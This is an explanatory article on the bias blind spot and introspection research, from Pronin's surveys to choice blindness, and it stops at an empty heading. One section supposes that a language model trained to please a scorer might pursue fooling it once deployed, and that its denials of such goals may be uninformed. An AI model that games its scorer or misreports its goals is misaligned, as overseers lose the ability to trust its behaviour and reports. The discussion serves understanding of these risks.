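# The bias blind spot and the introspection illusion in judging what has influenced oneself

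## What the bias blind spot is and why it bears on self-reports

The bias blind spot is people's tendency to rate themselves as less prone to bias than others. Psychologists named it in 2002 and have studied it since, mostly by asking people about themselves and about others and comparing the answers. It matters wherever someone has to rely on a self-report, which is a person's (or, more recently, an AI model's) account of their own states, motives or influences.

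Suppose an interviewer turns down a candidate with a foreign accent and afterwards wonders whether the accent influenced her decision. Thinking back, she remembers a vague answer about budgets, a gap in his work history, and wishing him well. She remembers no dislike of foreigners, so she concludes that she was fair. A colleague on the panel, who also voted no, tells her that he has searched his conscience and found nothing either. She is less sure that he was fair, because he seems to like people who sound like himself.

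The accent may have made no difference. To find out, someone would need evidence beyond her recollections, such as how she marked other candidates who gave equally vague answers in a local accent. She may be reporting her thoughts accurately, but the step from "I found no prejudice" to "no prejudice affected me" needs examining.

*Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2006), a review of the research, describes experiments in which people claimed to be free of racial or gender bias in situations where they had just shown it. In some of this work, those who claimed the most objectivity showed the most bias. Pronin also reports that doctors accept that gifts from drug companies sway other doctors but think they themselves resist.

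### Influence, bias and introspection

An influence on a judgement is anything without which the judgement would have been different. Influences need not be bad. For example, the interviewer was right to be influenced by the vague answer about budgets.

Psychologists disagree about what makes an influence a bias. Most definitions require that it lead to judgements that are wrong or second-best by some objective standard, or that break an accepted rule of reasoning. Others define a bias as an influence the person would not want. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) counted as a bias whatever people commonly regard as one, provided it met at least one of these definitions. If the accent lowered the candidate's marks, and the job did not depend on accent, it would be a bias under either definition, because it would have made the interviewer's verdict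 less accurate and she would have been sorry to learn of it.

Introspection is looking inward at one's own thoughts, feelings, motives and intentions. A non-conscious influence is something that changes a judgement or choice without the person being aware of its effect, though the person may be fully aware of the thing itself. The interviewer heard the accent but may not have noticed that it lowered her opinion of the answers. A non-conscious influence also need not be something the mind is hiding from itself. In *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn treat the blocking out of unwelcome thoughts as one obstacle to knowing oneself, and a disputed one. They consider it a more common problem that much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness, including processes behind perception and attitudes.

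People will also nearly always see a judgement they have just made as unbiased. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross point out that people do not claim to be immune to wishful thinking or closed-mindedness in general, and even admit past lapses. But a person who noticed a bias in a current judgement would adjust it until it seemed right, so the judgement they settle on will seem right to them. The interviewer can therefore sincerely say "I am as prone to prejudice as anyone" and still conclude, in each case, that prejudice did not affect the decision.

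### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of the blind spot often fail to distinguish three claims: that people rate themselves as less biased than others, that they do so because they rely on introspection, and that introspection cannot reveal the influences that bias them. People could rate themselves as less biased for some other reason, and introspection could miss these influences even if people didn't rate themselves that way.

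The gap in ratings is the easiest to establish, since it takes only a questionnaire. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found it in two experiments with 1,057 participants and 18 different biases. The gap alone doesn't show whether people deny their own biases or exaggerate everyone else's, and Pronin thinks that each happens some of the time. It also doesn't show whether any particular person is wrong, because someone on the interview panel must be the least biased.

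The gap need not come from introspection, since plain vanity could produce it even in people who never looked inward. To support the introspective explanation, researchers have to show that people consult different evidence when they judge themselves and when they judge others, and that this difference lowers their ratings of their own bias. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross think both are true. They argue that people treat their own introspections as close to a gold standard, and treat another person's as a hypothesis to accept or reject according to how plausible it sounds. They call this the introspection illusion: giving one's own introspections more weight as evidence about oneself than they deserve, and more than one gives to other people's. The interviewer does this when she is satisfied by her own clear conscience but not by her colleague's.

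Mandel and colleagues accepted that the gap exists but doubted that introspection explains it. They asked participants how much they had tried to get inside their own heads, or the average respondent's, when rating each bias. The extra reliance on introspection in judging oneself accounted for only about 1% of the variation between people in the size of the blind spot. They suspect that much of the gap comes from the questionnaires, which typically tell participants that people show a certain bias and then ask how much the average person shows it. The 1% figure is weaker evidence against introspection than it seems, because if everyone relied on introspection to the same degree, it could cause the entire gap without explaining any of the differences between people. The participants' accounts of how they reached their ratings were also self-reports. Still, the result shows that good evidence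 for the gap doesn't by itself establish what causes it.

The remaining claim is that introspection cannot reveal the influence. Testing it requires an experiment in which the researcher applies a known influence and then asks people what affected them. Ratings of self and others are not evidence for or against the claim, and neither are reports of how people arrived at those ratings. The answer may well differ from one influence to another. For example, most people know when they are putting off a dull task, but few would notice that a handsome face had improved their opinion of an essay. The claim could also hold in a population with no blind spot. People who had learned that introspection misses such influences would rate themselves about as biased as others, even though their own introspection still missed them.

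For anyone deciding whether to believe a self-report, this last claim carries the most weight. Finding nothing is evidence of fairness only to the extent that the search would have turned something up had the person been unfair. Some invented numbers make the point. Say the interviewer starts out thinking it equally likely that the accent swayed her and that it did not. Say also that a search of her thoughts comes up empty 99 times in 100 when the accent did not sway her, and 95 times in 100 when it did. After an empty search, the probability that it swayed her is

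0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.99) ≈ 0.49.

Finding no sign of influence lowers the probability that the accent swayed her only from 50% to 49%. If introspection missed this sort of influence only 10 times in 100, the same finding would lower the probability to about 9%, though she would be no more sincere.

### Where the idea came from

The research grew out of an older question about how people explain behaviour. In *The actor and the observer* (1971, usually cited from its 1972 reprint), Jones and Nisbett proposed that people tend to explain their own actions by the situation and other people's by character. For example, a driver who cuts in might say that the exit came up suddenly, while the driver behind thinks he is rude. Jones and Nisbett accepted that some of this is self-justification, but they put more stress on causes unrelated to self-esteem. People attend to the situation when they act, but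 to the person when they watch someone else act. They also know their own intentions directly and have to guess at other people's.

Later evidence does not support Jones and Nisbett's actor-observer asymmetry as a general law. After correction for publication bias, the average difference between how people explain their own behavior and how they explain other people's is about zero across the published studies, although the asymmetry does appear for negative events. The bias blind spot does not depend on this asymmetry. Later researchers instead drew on two remarks that Jones and Nisbett made almost in passing. One was that people have private access to their own intentions. The other was that if I think I am responding to the situation as it is, and you respond differently, I will attribute the difference to something about you.

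Lee Ross and Andrew Ward developed the remark about disagreement into an account of what they called naive realism, the assumption that one sees things as they are, so that people who disagree must be misinformed or biased. Gustav Ichheiser had described the same tendency in 1949. *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (1995), an early study in this line by Robinson, Keltner and colleagues including Ward and Ross, reported something very like a blind spot among students on opposite sides of the abortion debate and of a dispute over a racially charged attack. Partisans thought ideology influenced their own views less than it influenced the views of their opponents, and also less than it influenced those of their allies. The difference from allies is harder to explain by loyalty.

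Most earlier studies had examined one bias at a time. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked people about a range of biases, found that on average they rated themselves as less biased than others, and named the effect. They proposed that people have no direct access to the processes that bias them, so they have to infer bias, usually from a mismatch between what someone believes and what seems to be true. Other people's opinions often produce such mismatches, but one's own current opinions never do, because they are what one compares everything else with. On this argument, even a person with no vanity would still detect bias mainly in others. Pronin and colleagues did not rule vanity out, and concluded that motives and limits on awareness reinforce each other.

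The 2004 paper by Pronin, Gilovich and Ross made the weight people give to introspection central to explaining the bias blind spot, alongside naive realism. Ross had made his name with work on what he called the "fundamental attribution error", the habit of explaining people's conduct by their character when circumstances would explain it better. Looking back on his career in *From the Fundamental Attribution Error to the Truly Fundamental Attribution Error* (2018), he described the illusion that one is more objective than other people as the truly fundamental error.

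### Why people put the question to AI models

A language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots and software agents, begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. Given some text, the model uses these numbers to compute a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probabilities of the words that actually came next. The trained model is good at continuing almost any kind of text, but it is not yet a useful assistant.

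The next step is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on chosen examples or rewards. With examples, developers collect the sort of answers they want and the model learns to predict them. In reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, the model produces its own answers or attempts whole tasks. Each attempt is scored by a human rater, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output that scored well.

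Developers choose a model's training examples and how its outputs are scored, and training strengthens whatever tendencies produce high scores. Nobody specifies the model's goals directly, if a goal means a steady tendency to steer towards some outcome. A model that tends to solve the user's problem and one that tends towards whatever the scorer will mark highly behave alike as long as the scorer marks only real solutions highly. They behave differently when there is a way to fool the scorer, which may not happen until the model is in use. People therefore want to know whether training gave a model goals that its developers did not intend. Nobody can yet determine a model's goals from its parameters with any confidence, but asking the model is easy and produces a fluent answer.

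When a model answers that training left it with no such goals, the listener is in roughly the same position as the interviewer's colleagues when she tells them she was fair. Both need to know whether the speaker would have noticed if the denial were false. The comparison is limited because the interviewer at least has memories and feelings to search, while a model may answer without consulting anything inside it that bears on its goals. It may simply continue the text in the way that human writing about AI, or its fine-tuning, has made likely. The model's listener also faces a difficulty that the colleagues do not, because the training that might have given the model an unintended goal also shaped how it answers questions about its goals.

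## How the gap between self and others is measured

Psychologists measure the blind spot in people with a short questionnaire. They describe a bias in a few sentences, usually calling it an "effect" or a "tendency" because "bias" sounds like an accusation. Then they ask how much the reader shows it and how much the average person does. For each bias they subtract the rating of oneself from the rating of others, and the blind spot score is the average of these differences:

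score = average of (rating of others − rating of oneself).

Someone who rates others 6, 5 and 7 on three biases, and herself 4, 5 and 5, gets differences of 2, 0 and 2, which average to a score of about 1.3. A positive score means she thinks she is less biased than others. A score of zero means only that she rates herself and others alike. She would score zero whether she rated herself and others 2 or 8 on every bias.

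### The first surveys

Pronin and colleagues gave their first questionnaire to 24 Stanford students as homework for a class on misunderstanding and conflict, before the class had discussed any of the eight biases in it. One was the self-serving tendency to credit one's successes to ability and blame one's failures on circumstances. The students rated how much they and the average American showed each bias, on a scale from 1 (not at all) through 5 (somewhat) to 9 (strongly). They gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75, a gap of 1.44 points. They rated themselves lower on all eight biases, regardless of whom they rated first. The students thus admitted to some bias but thought the average American had more.

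The students may have been right to rate themselves as less biased than the average American, since students at a selective university could well be less prone to some of these biases. They also rated one of their parents, whom they put below the average American on every bias and roughly level with themselves. Pronin and colleagues suspected that people are reluctant to claim superiority over a family member. Whatever the reason, the size of the gap between self and other depends on who the "other" is. Most studies use an anonymous average person, though *Everyone I Don’t Like Is Biased* (2026) extends the comparison to familiar people about whom the rater has strong feelings.

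For their second survey, Pronin and colleagues asked 30 students in the following year's class to compare themselves with their average classmate on the same eight biases. The students rated themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85. The gap had shrunk to 0.80, and on four of the biases it was too small to distinguish from chance. The switch to classmates could have reduced the gap, but so could the new descriptions, which said that "some people" show each tendency where the first survey had said "people". The researchers worried that the old wording practically obliged students to give others a high rating, which is close to the complaint that Mandel and colleagues made twenty years later.

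The second survey also included three failings that people tend to notice in themselves: procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy (expecting to finish a task sooner than one does). The planning fallacy is a bias like the others, but a missed deadline eventually exposes it. On these three items the students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates (5.68 against 5.05), though the difference could easily be due to chance. Pronin and colleagues took this as a sign that the blind spot depends on not noticing the bias. Students who just wanted to look good would presumably also have claimed to procrastinate less than their classmates.

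### What a gap proves

The second survey has a clear advantage over the first because the students were rating the same group they belonged to. Suppose every student had rated both herself and her average classmate correctly. The self-ratings would then average to the true class average, and each rating of the average classmate would equal it too, so the gap would be zero. (The gap would still be zero if each student left herself out when rating her classmates, because the omissions cancel over the whole class.) The observed gap of 0.80 therefore means that some of the ratings were wrong, provided that the students used the scale the same way for themselves and for others.

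The gap between the students' average rating of their own bias (5.05) and of their classmates' bias (5.85) does not show which ratings were inaccurate. If the true average was 5.85, the students were right about their classmates and underrated their own bias. If it was 5.05, they were right about themselves and overrated their classmates' bias. If it was 7, they underrated both, and their own bias by more.

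Nor does the gap say which people were wrong. Imagine ten colleagues, of whom eight have a true bias of 4 and two have a true bias of 9. The average is

(8 × 4 + 2 × 9) ÷ 10 = 5.

If all ten people rate themselves and the average correctly, the eight with a bias rating of 4 each score 5 − 4 = 1, and the two with a rating of 9 each score 5 − 9 = −4. Eight of the ten have correctly rated themselves less biased than average, but the average score is zero because the two large negative scores balance the eight small positive ones.

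If the two most biased colleagues mistakenly give themselves a 4, all ten have a score of 1, and so does the group, which correctly indicates that someone has made a mistake. But the ten questionnaires are identical, so nobody can tell from them which two are mistaken. They could also come from a group in which everyone's true bias was 4 and everyone slightly overestimated the others' bias.

Finding that most people in a sample rate themselves as less biased than average is weak evidence of a bias blind spot, because most people in a skewed group can be below the average. The average gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others is better evidence, as long as the raters are a fair sample of the people they rate. The 24 students in the first survey were not a fair sample of Americans, so their gap of 1.44, though larger, is weaker evidence than the gap of 0.80 in the second survey.

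### Biases the raters had just shown

To get beyond general impressions, Pronin and colleagues next asked people about a bias most of them had just shown. They had 91 Stanford students compare themselves with the average Stanford student on six traits: dependability, objectivity, consideration for others, snobbery, deceptiveness and selfishness. Of the 91, 79 rated themselves better than average. On the next page, the students read that 70% to 80% of people do this. They then had to say how they would rate on the most objective measures available.

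Of the 79, only 19 (24%) said that such measures would rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves. Another 63% thought their ratings were accurate, and 13% thought they had been too modest.

Some of these students were surely right, so the researchers assumed that up to about half of the 91, or 46 people, really could be better than average. That means at least 33 of the 79 who had rated themselves better than average were mistaken. At most 19 of them admitted it, so at least 14 denied a bias they had just shown. The researchers' assumption is strictly true only if "average" means the median, the person in the middle of the ranking. More than half can be better than the mean, as the ten colleagues illustrate, so the number of mistaken denials may have been lower. Embarrassment doesn't seem likely to explain the denials, since the students had just learned that most people have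 this bias, and the researchers had practically invited them to admit it.

In the last of these studies, the researchers controlled the influence themselves. Twenty pairs of students who didn't know each other matched 18 photographs to 18 self-descriptions, in what they believed was a test of social intelligence. The experimenter then gave them invented scores. One student in each pair, chosen at random, was told they had got 14 right and ranked at the 80th percentile, and the other was told they had got 6 right and ranked at the 30th. Each then rated the test's validity on a scale from 1 to 7.

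In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score rated the test more highly than the partner did. The high scorers in those pairs rated its validity 4.53 on average, and the low scorers 2.13. The students then read about the tendency to favor tests on which one does well, looked at both partners' scores and ratings, and judged how much each partner's score had influenced his or her opinion of the test. Students in the 15 pairs rated this influence 4.30 out of 7 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves.

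Because the scores were random, winners and losers should have thought equally well of the test, apart from chance, unless the scores influenced them. The surveys had no such check on how biased anyone was. However, Pronin and colleagues left out the five pairs that had not shown the bias, and some of the remaining 15 could have disagreed about the test for other reasons. Nearly all of the gap in rated influence came from the winners, who rated their own score's influence at 3.67 and their partner's at 5.00, while the losers rated them at 3.40 and 3.60. When the researchers asked instead whether the ratings reflected a "self-protective" tendency, the gap was smaller (4.07 against 3.67) and could have been chance.

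The students who failed had condemned the test more strongly than those who passed had praised it, so the failing students' opinions may simply have looked more biased. The study had no pairs in which both students had failed. Such pairs would have helped to test this explanation, because each student would have judged an opinion much like their own.

### A standard scale and larger samples

The 2002 samples were small and came mostly from one university. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, set out to turn the questionnaire into a standard test for comparing individuals. They began with 27 descriptions of biases, some taken from Pronin and colleagues, and gave them to 172 people recruited online. They dropped descriptions that duplicated one another or did not fit well with the rest, which left 14. Participants rate themselves and the average American on each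 bias from 1 to 7, and the score is again the average difference.

People rated the average American as more susceptible than themselves to all 14 biases. The gap was widest for the bandwagon effect, which is believing or doing something because many others do (5.73 for the average American, 3.60 for oneself). It was narrowest for the tendency to be sceptical of evidence that one's own habits are dangerous (5.31 against 4.48). Some items were worded in a way that made the bias hard to deny. In one, people read that psychologists have shown an unconscious tendency to be less generous to people of another race, and that it affects everyone from doctors to taxi drivers. They still rated themselves 3.45 on it and the average American 5.01.

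In five further samples, totaling 661 people, the average score was 1.48. About 85% of participants scored above zero by a fairly lenient statistical test, and only one scored reliably below zero. The participants were American residents rating the average American, so they were more like the people they rated than the Stanford students had been, although volunteers for online surveys are not a random sample either.

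The scores are also consistent. People who saw themselves as less prone than others to one bias tended to say the same about the other biases, and when 83 participants repeated the test eight days later, their new scores correlated 0.80 with their old ones (1 would be perfect agreement). This does not show that the scores are accurate, because a person who always rated others a point higher than herself would also get the same score every time.

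The blind spot score does not seem to measure only vanity. It was unrelated to narcissism or to a general sense of superiority, and only weakly correlated with self-esteem (0.15). But people with higher scores tended to over-claim more, meaning that they said they had heard of things that do not exist, such as "plates of parallax". Psychologists treat this as a sign of self-flattery. Scopelliti and colleagues also asked people to compare themselves with others at two easy tasks, including using a computer mouse, and two hard ones, including juggling. High scorers rated themselves somewhat higher than other participants did on the easy tasks and somewhat lower on the hard ones. Someone who merely wanted to feel superior would have rated herself higher on both. The researchers concluded that high scorers focus on themselves and forget that nearly everyone can use a mouse and hardly anyone can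 juggle.

The most direct check on the original surveys is a set of replications that Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) report in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*. They used the eight biases and three failings from the second survey, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not adjust the analysis to suit the results.

| Sample | Biases: self | Biases: others | Failings: self | Failings: others |
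|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 students in Hong Kong | 5.60 | 6.35 | 6.20 | 6.49 |
| 303 Americans | 4.64 | 5.78 | 5.35 | 5.87 |
| 621 Americans | 4.69 | 6.48 | 5.52 | 6.25 |

The gap for biases appeared in all three samples, even among the Hong Kong students, who were taking a social psychology course and already knew something about biases in judgement. The pooled gap was 1.00 standard deviations, compared with 0.86 in the 2002 survey. The standard deviation measures how much the gap varies from person to person.

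The results for procrastination, public speaking and the planning fallacy did not match those of the original study. In both American samples, people also rated themselves better than others on these, though by less than on the biases. For this reason, an online atlas of replications, which lists no other direct replication of Pronin and colleagues, records the outcome as "mixed". The smaller gap still fits the idea that people are more modest about failings they can see in themselves. But the fact that there is a gap at all suggests that failing to notice a bias is not the only cause.

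Chandrashekar and colleagues think the original survey was too small to detect the gap for failings. That may be part of the answer, but the original students rated themselves *worse* than their classmates, and a small sample does not obviously explain a difference in the opposite direction. The comparison group could matter too. The Stanford students compared themselves with classmates, and the Hong Kong students with others at their university. The Hong Kong students' gap for failings was also too small to distinguish from chance. The clearest gap came from the 621 Americans, who compared themselves with the average American.

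The same researchers repeated the study in which people rated their own traits and then read about the better-than-average effect. Only 9 of 43 students (21%) and 109 of 621 Americans (18%) said they had rated themselves too favourably. These percentages are lower than the original 24%, but unlike that figure, they include people who had rated themselves as average or worse and so had nothing to admit.

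Questionnaires like these could create a gap by having people compare themselves with a vaguely described stranger. Replications of a related finding give some reason to suspect this. Pronin and Kugler reported in 2010 that people think their own decisions and lives are less predictable than other people's. *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* describes three replications of that experiment, in which the difference was considerably smaller than in the original. It shrank further or disappeared when the same person rated both self and other, apparently because people corrected themselves once they saw the two ratings together. In the bias blind spot surveys by Pronin, Scopelliti, Chandrashekar and their colleagues, however, the gap remained even though the same person gave both ratings.

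### Doctors and forensic examiners

In some professions, thinking oneself unbiased has practical consequences. Chandrashekar and colleagues credit Dana and Loewenstein (2003) with the finding that some doctors think drug companies' gifts sway only their colleagues. Any particular doctor may be immune, but they cannot all be right, since each is one of the colleagues the others have in mind. A doctor who believes that gifts do not affect her also has no reason to refuse them to avoid being biased.

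A forensic examiner who has heard that the suspect confessed may see a better match between two fingerprints than she otherwise would. Laboratories can prevent this with blind testing, which withholds case information the examiner doesn't need. In *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2018) surveyed 403 experienced examiners in 21 countries, who regarded their own judgements as nearly infallible and showed only a limited understanding of cognitive bias. A laboratory can test an examiner's claim to be almost always right, unlike a rating of oneself against an average person, by secretly including samples for which it already knows the answer.

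### Ability, and bias actually shown

In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), West, Meserve and Stanovich tested whether intelligent people have a smaller blind spot. They asked participants about common reasoning errors such as base-rate neglect, which is judging how likely something is while ignoring how common it is in general. Participants showed the gap on every error, and it was, if anything, larger among those with more cognitive ability.

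West and colleagues noted that most cognitive biases are less common among people of higher ability, so an able person who rates herself as less biased than average may be partly right. Jonah Lehrer's account of the study instead presented clever people as more prone to bias. A comment in *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects to his account.

Scopelliti and colleagues found weak and mixed relationships between ability and the blind spot. People with higher blind spot scores did slightly worse on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance test, but no worse on the verbal part. Participants reported their SAT scores from memory, and fewer than half of those asked supplied them. High scorers on the blind spot measure also did somewhat worse on a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers (a correlation of −0.23). Yet they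 were slightly more likely to say that they enjoyed thinking hard and were open to new experiences. Ability may slightly increase or decrease the blind spot, but it does not remove it.

People with high blind spot scores claim to be less biased than others. They should make better decisions if they are right, and worse ones if the blind spot is just another symptom of poor judgement. Scopelliti and colleagues gave 100 people six tests of decision-making, including tests of overconfidence and of the tendency to keep spending on a failing project because of money already spent. Blind spot scores were not reliably related to results on any of the six, and the average correlation was 0.08.

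A sample of 100 can easily miss a weak relationship, and three of the six tests gave rather inconsistent measurements, which would tend to hide any relationship. Most of the tests also measured different biases from the 14 that people had rated. West and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing people's ratings on a particular bias with how much they showed that same bias, and they too found little or no relationship. If that is right, someone's claim to be less prone than others to a given bias is very weak evidence that she is. Pronin's review describes experiments in which the people who claimed the most objectivity showed the most bias, but a claim to be objective is a different measure from the gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others.

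Comparing people's ratings of themselves and others with the measured size of an influence can also show which ratings are wrong. People are more likely to believe a statement if they have seen it before, whether or not it is true, and experimenters can measure this effect by repeating some statements and not others. Mattavelli, Béna and colleagues (2024) found in *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments* that people underestimate the effect on others and underestimate it even more on themselves. The gap for repetition therefore does not come from overestimating how much others are affected.

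## Why looking inward can miss what shaped a judgement

Saying that something influenced a judgement is partly a claim about how the person would have judged without it. An interviewer who turned down a candidate with a foreign accent can remember that interview, but she never held the same interview with a candidate who sounded local. She therefore can't compare the two, however honestly she searches her thoughts.

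Researchers compare groups of people to find influences that looking inward can miss. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people to guess the length of a river they know little about. Before guessing, each person says whether the river is longer or shorter than either 500 km or 3,000 km, with a coin toss deciding which number they see. Psychologists call such a number an anchor, because people's estimates tend to stay near it. If people guess 1,000 km on average after seeing the low anchor and 2,000 km after seeing the high one, the choice of anchor must have shifted the average guess by roughly 1,000 km, because chance would hardly ever produce so large a difference between two groups of about 500.

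Maria saw the high anchor and guessed 1,900 km. She remembers thinking that the river crosses two countries, that the Rhine is about 1,200 km long, and that this river is probably longer. She also remembers the figure of 3,000, which she dismissed as far too high. All of this is true. Tom saw the low anchor, had the same thoughts about the Rhine, and also guessed 1,900 km, since guesses in both groups vary a good deal. The effect of the anchor on Maria is

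her guess after seeing 3,000 − her guess after seeing 500.

The first number is 1,900, but the second doesn't exist, and the group averages don't supply it. The averages would differ by 1,000 km if the high anchor raised everyone's guess by 1,000 km, but also if it raised half the guesses by 2,000 km and left the rest unchanged, and Maria could belong to either half. All 1,000 people could truthfully report finding no sign of the anchor's effect in their memories, even though the effect existed.

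Memory can sometimes help. If Maria recalled thinking "3,000 is too long, so take off a third", she would have good reason to infer that a lower starting number would have led her to a lower guess. Without a remembered step like this, she would have no such basis for inferring the influence.

### Stockings, accents and detergents

The best-known evidence that people miss influences of this kind is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review that includes some small experiments of its own.

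In one experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments. They were not sure why it occurred, but suggested that shoppers tend to look from left to right and hold off choosing until they have seen the later items.

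In another study, students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful. Most who saw the warm version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their liking for the man had affected these ratings. Those who had seen the cold version thought that his accent, appearance and mannerisms had made them like him less. But he had the same accent in both versions, so the accent can't explain why one group liked him less than the other.

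Even someone with a perfect memory can't compare their answer with the one they would have given without the influence, as a third experiment shows. Students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the related pair raised the frequency of the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%, so about half of the students who gave that answer after learning the pair would have given it anyway. Nearly all of them could still recall the word pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide is the best-known detergent, or that their mothers use it. Those explanations may well have been right for the half who would have given the same answer anyway.

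When Nisbett and Wilson asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. But the number who said so bore little relation to the number affected. For some words, nobody reported an influence. For others, up to 2.4 times as many students reported an influence as were estimated to have been influenced.

People also reported influences that had made no detectable difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Students whose version left out a description of the baby's messy crib found the story just as moving, but 86% of those who read the description said it added to the emotional impact. Other students watched a film while someone ran a power saw in the corridor. The noise had no measurable effect on their ratings of the film, but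 55% thought it had lowered at least one rating.

The closest real counterpart to the river example is an unpublished study by Borgida, Nisbett and Tversky, which Nisbett and Wilson summarise. Sixty students guessed how people had behaved on average in three experiments, some of them after hearing what one participant had done. In some cases this information moved the guesses much closer to that participant's behaviour, and in others it had no effect. The students said they had relied on it moderately every time.

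### Explaining oneself as an observer would

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own behaviour by drawing on causal theories, which are general beliefs about what usually causes a kind of behaviour, rather than by inspecting what went on in their minds. A man who is asked why he enjoyed a party might say that he liked the people there. On their account, he has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, found a plausible answer, and at most checked that his worst enemies weren't there. Some causal theories come from explicit rules ("I stopped because the light was changing"), and others come from the surrounding culture or from patterns a person thinks she has noticed in herself. Many of these theories are true, and people who rely on a true one will often give the right explanation.

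If people explain their own judgements with theories that everyone shares, outsiders who know only the bare facts should give the same explanations, and should be right and wrong in the same places. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a fictitious job application. Women read a long file about an applicant for a post at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors: whether the file described her as attractive, gave her excellent academic credentials, mentioned a serious car accident, or said she spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each factor had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw a file, guessed how such factors would affect their ratings.

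| Rating | Readers' reports and the true effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The numbers are correlations. Readers were very accurate about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, presumably because everyone knows that good credentials suggest intelligence. But the outsiders, who had made no ratings, were just as accurate (0.98). On the other three qualities, the readers' reports had little or no correlation with the true effects but still closely matched the outsiders' guesses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), hearing about the spilled coffee strongly affected how flexible the readers thought the applicant was, without their realising it.

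Nisbett and Wilson argued that a correct report is evidence that someone is aware of an influence only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation. A doctor who says that chest pain led her to order a heart scan is probably right, but anyone who knows what doctors learn at medical school could guess the same reason.

### The contents of thought and their causes

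Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person knows what she is attending to, what she currently feels, what she thinks of something and what she plans to do, and that she knows these things better than any observer. They called this knowledge of content and distinguished it from knowledge of process, which is knowing how a stimulus led to a response. The interviewer knows that she found an answer vague but may not know what made it seem vague.

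Because thoughts come in sequence, people can mistake an earlier thought for the explanation of a later one. Nisbett and Wilson describe an acquaintance who said he knew exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name: he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But this doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname.

In experiments of 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he walked past and set one cord swinging as if by accident. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it as a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, said he had imagined monkeys swinging from trees. He probably had, and the image may have helped him,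 but he didn't mention the swinging cord. Maier also gave some people a useless hint before the useful one, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had played any part.

Shoppers choosing stockings have no obvious motive for hiding from themselves the effect of position on their choice. If Wilson and Dunn are right that much of the mind is simply inaccessible, the shoppers also have no hidden memory of the influence that they could recover by searching harder.

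### Reasons for a choice nobody made

From experiments like these, researchers can show that people as a group overlooked an influence, but they usually can't identify a particular person whose explanation is false. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to do so. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph instead.

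Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) as they happened. The total was at most 26% even after counting every swap they identified later, including possible lucky guesses. People were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked very different. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

People who didn't notice that the photographs had been swapped went on to explain why they preferred the face they had rejected. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the ordinary ones. Some explanations cited features that only the rejected face had, so those features can't have been the reasons for the choice. Others seem to have kept something of the original reason, because they fitted only the face the person had first picked. An example is praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped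 photograph looked solemn.

Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, got similar results with jam and tea. People tasted or smelled two varieties, chose one, and then explained their choice while sampling it again. When the researchers had secretly swapped the varieties, people noticed no more than a third of the time overall, and no more than half the time even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

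Choice blindness is good evidence that people can fluently and sincerely give an explanation they have just made up. It is weaker evidence about why people choose as they do, because the participants may have had good reasons for the original choice and then forgotten them, or may never have cared much which face they picked. The trick also depends on participants not suspecting it. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps if they had been asked to look for them.

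The researchers also described such an experiment to the participants who had noticed nothing, before telling them that they had just taken part in one. Of these participants, 84% thought they would have noticed the swaps, so they had not only missed them but also misjudged how likely they were to do so.

### What the critics dispute

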